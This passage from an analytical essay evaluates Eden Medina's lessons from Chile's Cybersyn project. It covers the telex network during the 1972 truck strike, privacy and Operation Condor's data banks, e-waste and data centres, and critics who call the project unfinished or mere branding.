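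Loeber also sees a danger in Cyberfolk, another of Beer's Chilean projects. Beer wanted to put dials in people's homes so that viewers watching a political speech on television could show how satisfied they were with the government. He had a few prototypes made and tried them in small groups, but the project went no further. Loeber can easily imagine a government abusing the device or partisans manipulating it. Medina defends Cybersyn on the grounds that it collected a little data about production, whereas Cyberfolk would have collected political opinions. Loeber concludes that having a socialist or democratic government does not guarantee that officials will handle data responsibly.

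Grandin accepts Morozov's account of Cybersyn but says it misses what came after the coup. Pinochet had no use for a planning system but did want computers. Under Operation Condor, the South American dictatorships of the 1970s hunted down their opponents together and kept a shared data bank of intelligence on people and organisations at a centre in Chile. Grandin quotes John Dinges's history of Condor, in which an FBI agent says he learned that the CIA had given Chile's secret police computer systems and training, which he presumed were used for the data bank. In Uruguay, officials used computers to classify every citizen by "degree of dangerousness".

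Grandin concedes that this was not big data in today's sense, though he thinks the idea was the same. Neither he nor Morozov shows that Amazon's use of data descends from Cybersyn, so "origins" is too strong a word for what they found. But Grandin's account supports Medina's lesson better than her own arguments do. Within a few years of the coup, Chile's rulers were using files on individuals to find and kill people. Cybersyn's records of raw materials and energy would have helped them little, and even its attendance index gave only a percentage, without names. Not collecting personal data therefore protects people even if a new regime repeals the rules on access.

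In the most recent of these readings, an economic simulation study titled *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) describes Cybersyn as a "feedback architecture" in which factories supplied data, only selected problems moved up the hierarchy and people made the decisions. He does not take it as proof that anyone could optimise a national economy from the centre. His description is close to Medina's view of the design, though Benadof's memory suggests that problems were not always selected as planned.

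The paper examines a program that compares a computer planner with simulated markets. The planner performs much better, with an average welfare loss of 0.10 against 0.27 for the better of two market systems. But the program counts rights violations as part of the loss and sets the planner's violations at zero. Fernández Salguero lists this among the choices that favour the planner, and he adds that being able to compute a plan does not determine who controls the system or how it protects people's rights.

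## Old equipment, the 1972 strike and the limits of technology

The team also had to build Cybersyn around the shortage of equipment that kept Santiago from watching factories closely. Medina's third lesson in Jacobin is that people can do more with less by putting older machines to new uses. Her fifth is that machines alone will not make a better world. Her main example for the third lesson, the government's response to a national strike in October 1972, also supports the fifth, because that response depended at least as much on how the government organised people as on its equipment.

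### One computer and 400 telex machines

Chile had about fifty computers in the early 1970s, most of them outdated. The state computer company, ECOM, owned four mainframes, all in heavy demand, and its director could offer Beer time on only one. Buying more was difficult because the country was running short of foreign currency and the Nixon administration had imposed what Medina calls an "invisible blockade", which cut Chile's access to aid and bank credit.

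IBM also reduced its operations after the election because it feared nationalisation, according to the Jacobin essay. In 2012, however, Medina told Álvarez that IBM tried to stay on good terms with every Chilean government, whatever its ideology, and moved trained staff to other countries when politics became unstable. Both accounts can be true if IBM withdrew people and business without cutting ties with the state.

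Beer's solution was to connect the one mainframe to the factories by telex. ENTEL, the national telecommunications company, had 400 telex machines in storage that the previous government had bought in the 1960s and never installed. Medina explains in the MIT Press Reader that these machines let the team start work without immediately importing more. She says in Jacobin that the solution worked. Her figures for the network vary from more than a hundred machines in the Álvarez interview to several hundred in Jacobin.

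Medina also compares the network with ARPANET, the American military system from which the internet developed. Chile's network was less sophisticated, but it cost less and used fewer technical resources. The comparison is slightly too favorable to Cybersyn, because ARPANET let computers exchange data with one another and Cybersyn had only one computer. That made no difference to someone sending a message from the far north to Santiago, but it is a good reason not to call the system an early internet.

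### The October strike

In October 1972 forty thousand truck owners stopped work to protest against the government. They refused to carry food, fuel or raw materials and blocked roads, sometimes violently. In the following days other business associations supported them and locked out their own workers and customers, while people on the right hoarded or destroyed consumer goods. Medina writes in *Cabinet* that the strikers had substantial funding from the US government and looked able to shut down the country indefinitely.

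Flores proposed a central command centre in the presidential palace. It would bring together the president, the cabinet, the leaders of the coalition's parties and representatives of the National Labor Federation, each of whom could get things done through their own organisation. He also set up centres for transport, industry, energy, banking, agriculture, health and the supply of goods. Telex machines, many already in place for Cybersyn, connected these centres to the palace.

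The industrial centre, at CORFO, had twenty machines clacking at once. "The noise was indescribable," Beer said. He estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. They came from the whole length of Chile, more than 5,000 kilometres, and the government used them to learn which roads were open, where its trucks were and which places most needed fuel or raw materials.

Medina reports in her 2006 article that Gustavo Silva, CORFO's executive secretary for energy, credited the network with coordinating 200 trucks that stayed loyal to the government. That was one truck for every 200 drivers on strike. With so few trucks, it was very important not to send any to a blocked road or to a plant that could wait for fuel.

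The strike ended on 2 November. Medina says in *Cabinet* that people inside and outside the Cybersyn team agree that the network helped the government survive. Neither that article nor the Jacobin essay explains how the strike ended, so a reader could easily conclude that the telex machines ended it. Her 2006 article makes clear that the settlement involved a political concession, in which Allende brought three senior members of the military into his cabinet.

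In his 2023 notes on Medina's book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi finds no sign that the people coordinating the trucks used Cyberstride, the operations room or any cybernetic principle. He thinks the main advantage of telex over the telephone was that it left a written record without anyone taking notes, and that telegrams would have worked as well. He accepts that the network probably gave the government more time and a better bargaining position.

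Shalizi may be too strict about the cybernetics. Flores gave each sector its own centre and linked them all to the palace, which is at least close to Beer's idea of dividing control between the parts of an organisation and its head, though a government in an emergency might have done the same without having read Beer. Shalizi's remark about telegrams is compatible with Medina's third lesson, since it implies that even older equipment would have been enough. But it weakens her claim in Jacobin, "And it worked". She is referring there to joining a computer to telex machines, and her evidence is the strike, when people were sending messages to other people and did not need the computer.

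### Which parts worked

The Jacobin essay leaves out better evidence from the months after the strike. CORFO began combining telex data into a daily report on production, transport and points of crisis, with charts and graphs, and someone carried it by hand to the palace. According to the 2006 article, the figures were several days old, but the government had previously waited six months for economic statistics. It could follow the rises and falls in national production this way until September 1973. By May 1973, the firms connected to the system made up about a quarter of the nationalised industries and brought in half of the sector's revenue.

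Cyberstride produced its first printout on 21 March 1972, and Beer sent a delighted telex to a colleague in England: "The whole thing was impossible and we did it." But early warnings require recent figures, and 99% Invisible reports that factory data came in slowly. Shalizi concludes from Medina's book that the delay made Cyberstride a complete flop at catching problems before they became serious. Busy managers then had little reason to send their figures promptly, which made the delay worse. He adds, though he did not find this in the book, that managers could have falsified their figures to hide a problem or get an easier target, and would have had more reason to do so if the system had become important.

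The team tested the unfinished simulator on national statistics and got poor results, which they blamed on the time it took to compile the statistics. On 8 September 1973, three days before the coup, Allende asked the team to move the little-used operations room, the most futuristic part of Cybersyn, to the palace. Medina writes in the MIT Press Reader that his reason is unclear and that he may have been willing to try anything. Shalizi, citing a page of her book, says Allende seems to have wanted to be closer to the centre of the telex network, Cybersyn's oldest technology.

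Medina's claim therefore holds for the messaging network, the only component the government used regularly, and in part for the reporting of production data. It does not hold for the forecasting, the simulation or the operations room.

### Electronic waste and data centres

Medina concludes from this that using devices for longer would reduce electronic waste. Manufacturers make products that soon become outdated, people throw them away, and workers in countries such as China, India and Pakistan risk exposure to lead and other toxic metals when they recover the valuable materials. Writing in Jacobin in 2015, she reported that Americans disposed of 29.4 million computers and 129 million mobile devices in 2009, and that in 2012 the United States produced 9.4 million tonnes of electronic waste, more than any other country.

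The problem has grown since then. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, projects in its *Global E-waste Monitor 2024* that the world will produce 82 million tonnes of e-waste in 2030. Documented collection and recycling covered 22.3 per cent of it in 2022, and ITU expects that share to fall to 20 per cent by 2030 if policies stay as they are.

Cybersyn is an awkward example of reuse. The team turned to telex because it could not get computers, and nobody had ever used the 400 machines in ENTEL's store, so the project did not extend the life of anything people were about to throw away. The operations room needed new fibreglass chairs and projection equipment imported from Britain. Old machines can also use far more electricity than new ones for the same work, which Medina does not discuss. The project supports a narrower point, that engineers can meet a need with equipment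 others consider obsolete.

Her argument about data centres has a firmer basis in the history. Storing data takes water and electricity, though people speak of "the cloud" as if it had no physical existence. She reported in 2015 that a 15-megawatt data centre could use up to 360,000 gallons of water a day. The National Security Agency's new centre in Utah needed a million gallons a day and 65 megawatts of power. She asks governments and companies to be more selective about what data they collect, instead of storing vast amounts simply because they can. Cybersyn is a fair model for this, because it kept each factory's list of indexes short, and the same restraint would save water and electricity today.

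### A set of gadgets or a reform of management

Throughout the project, Beer complained that people saw Cybersyn as a collection of technological fixes rather than a way to restructure how Chile managed its economy, as he had intended. "The target is to transform the whole of industrial management," he wrote in an October 1972 report, and he hoped to do it within a year. Medina bases her fifth lesson on this complaint. She thinks Beer would be just as frustrated by governments that put their existing forms online without asking whether the offices behind them work well.

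Some of Beer's Chilean colleagues called him a genius but often found his proposals politically unrealistic. Raúl Espejo, the project's director, told him that ideology was a secondary problem in the short term and that the team should build models for the economy's practical problems. "Through them we can dismantle the bureaucracy," Espejo wrote. He too wanted to change the organisation, and expected useful tools to do it. According to the 2006 article, Beer grew increasingly frustrated with this technocratic approach during 1973.

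Beer was partly responsible for the misunderstanding that Cybersyn was about a computer. He urged the government to feature the project in its propaganda as a symbol of Chilean technological prowess, and he had the folk singer Ángel Parra write a song for the factory floor called "Litany for a Computer and a Baby About to Be Born".

Medina's modern example is the smart city, where officials install sensors and offer apps and online services in the belief that these will improve urban life. She draws on the sociologist Robert Hollands, who argues that such schemes may attract technically skilled workers, push out others, and divert a city's money from more important needs. Hollands wants a city to study how people's interactions produce inequalities of power before it chooses technology to reduce them.

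Cybersyn supports the warning better than the remedy. Its designers began with a theory of organisation and a political aim, as Hollands recommends, but their engineers still ignored workers in the factories. Thinking about power before choosing equipment is sensible, but somebody also has to make sure that the people installing it act on that thinking.

### How the strike divided Flores and Beer

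In her Jacobin essay, Medina agrees with Beer about the limits of technology. In the MIT Press Reader, she describes Flores's doubts after October 1972, which went further than Beer's. Flores still found Cybersyn useful, but no longer believed it could regulate problems on the scale Chile faced or change the structure of Chilean society. Even a finished system could do nothing about runaway inflation, the loss of foreign credit, falling copper prices, black-market hoarding or the threat of violence.

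Flores reached this view as he rose in the government. He believed Allende made him minister of the economy because of his success with the telex network. As minister, he hoped to win support through "a certain myth" about his scientific qualifications, so he kept using the prestige of science while losing faith in what it could do. Beer wrote that his relationship with Flores had "almost wholly collapsed".

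Beer drew the opposite conclusion from the strike. In December 1972 he drafted a report that extended cybernetics from production to distribution and consumption, and he redrew his plans so that Cybersyn became one part of a much larger system of government that began with the Chilean people. He made his proposals for worker control in the same months.

A second truck strike in August 1973 supported Flores's doubts. The government again used the network to find available trucks and open roads, but it could not stop opponents from attacking the trucks, buses and trains that kept running. By mid-August, twenty people had died. Beer could reply that Chile had never adopted his whole system, but reorganising CORFO would not have raised the price of copper or prevented a military coup. Beer later admitted that his model could not adequately represent the changes in economic management under Allende.

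Flores's experience makes the fifth lesson harsher than Medina's version in Jacobin, which is to change the organisation along with the technology. That is good advice for a city council improving its website, but Allende's government also faced opponents with money, weapons and foreign support, and it could not deal with them by managing itself better.

### Medina on AI

Medina's recorded remarks on AI, in the 2024 interview for Crossing Fronteras, are about teaching and learning at a university that specialises in science and engineering. A 2018 biography on the Greater Than Code website lists her as a member of the academic council of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and mentions her work on the limits of data-driven decision making. In *Kybernetes*, she criticised the use of prediction software in American courts, which is a related case. But she wrote the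 five lessons in 2015 with apps, sensors and online services in mind, and anyone who applies them to today's AI models is drawing their own inference.

### What an unfinished project can prove

All five lessons are open to the objection that, because of the coup, nobody knows how Cybersyn would have turned out. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski raise it in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), even though they believe modern computing makes a planned economy feasible. They ask whether anyone can learn much about peacetime planning on a global scale from a system that covered a limited number of enterprises, in one country close to civil war, and only partly relieved a dire situation.

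Jack Chadwick's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024), published in Jacobin like Medina's essay, is more hostile. He calls the project a "masterful branding effort" and says it was no road to socialism. In his account, workers at the Yarur textile mill went on strike in 1971 to demand that the state take over their plant, and a small, ambitious faction in the government exploited the turmoil that followed to push an esoteric scheme into the centre of economic policy. The German edition of Jacobin adds that some members of the coalition soon came to regard the scheme as counter-revolutionary. Beer's song and Flores's "myth" give the charge of branding some support, but branding does not explain the 2,000 messages a day, which the government needed regardless of anyone's motives in 1971.

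Medina concedes part of the objection in *Kybernetes*, where she writes that parts of her argument are "necessarily speculative". Her lessons from the strike and the engineers' neglect of the workers are based on what happened, while her claims about privacy and worker control rely much more on what the finished system would have done.

One defence is that an unfinished project can still widen what people can imagine. For *Other worlds* (2025), an article in the journal *Information Society*, researchers further trained AI language models on the words of Allende and Beer, interviewed the simulated men about the present, and had a model write five-year plans for an alternative history from 1973 to today. They say the work concerns the "inspirability" of other values, not the viability of planned economies. That is a fair aim, but it leaves aside the question that Phillips and Rozworski ask.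 A novel could serve the same purpose, and Jorge Baradit had already published one in 2008, *Synco*, set in an alternative 1979. Medina's history has an advantage over both because Chileans built a large part of what she describes.

Mariátegui offers a more useful reply in the nettime discussion of June 2026, where he objects to treating Cybersyn as an "exotic exception". In Argentina in the 1960s, Manuel Sadosky's computing institute at the University of Buenos Aires worked on public planning, and Oscar Varsavsky used numerical models to test different styles of development. In the 1970s the Bariloche Foundation answered *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's warning about scarce resources, with a world model built around meeting basic needs. Beer later worked in Uruguay, on a system called URUCIB, and in Venezuela, Colombia and Mexico. Mariátegui blames coups and dictatorships for ending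 many of the region's projects, and the free-market policies of the 1980s for discrediting the ideas behind them.

Beer's later projects in Uruguay and Mexico could help test Medina's lessons without guesswork about what Allende's government would have done next. She told Álvarez in 2012 that they did not get very far because they lacked political support or ran into too much bureaucracy. Mariátegui thinks URUCIB, the Uruguayan project, deserves more attention, and its head, Víctor Ganón, has written a book about it. If Medina is right about why the later projects stalled, they are better evidence for her fifth lesson than Cybersyn is, because their obstacle was the organisation, and no military coup cut them short.
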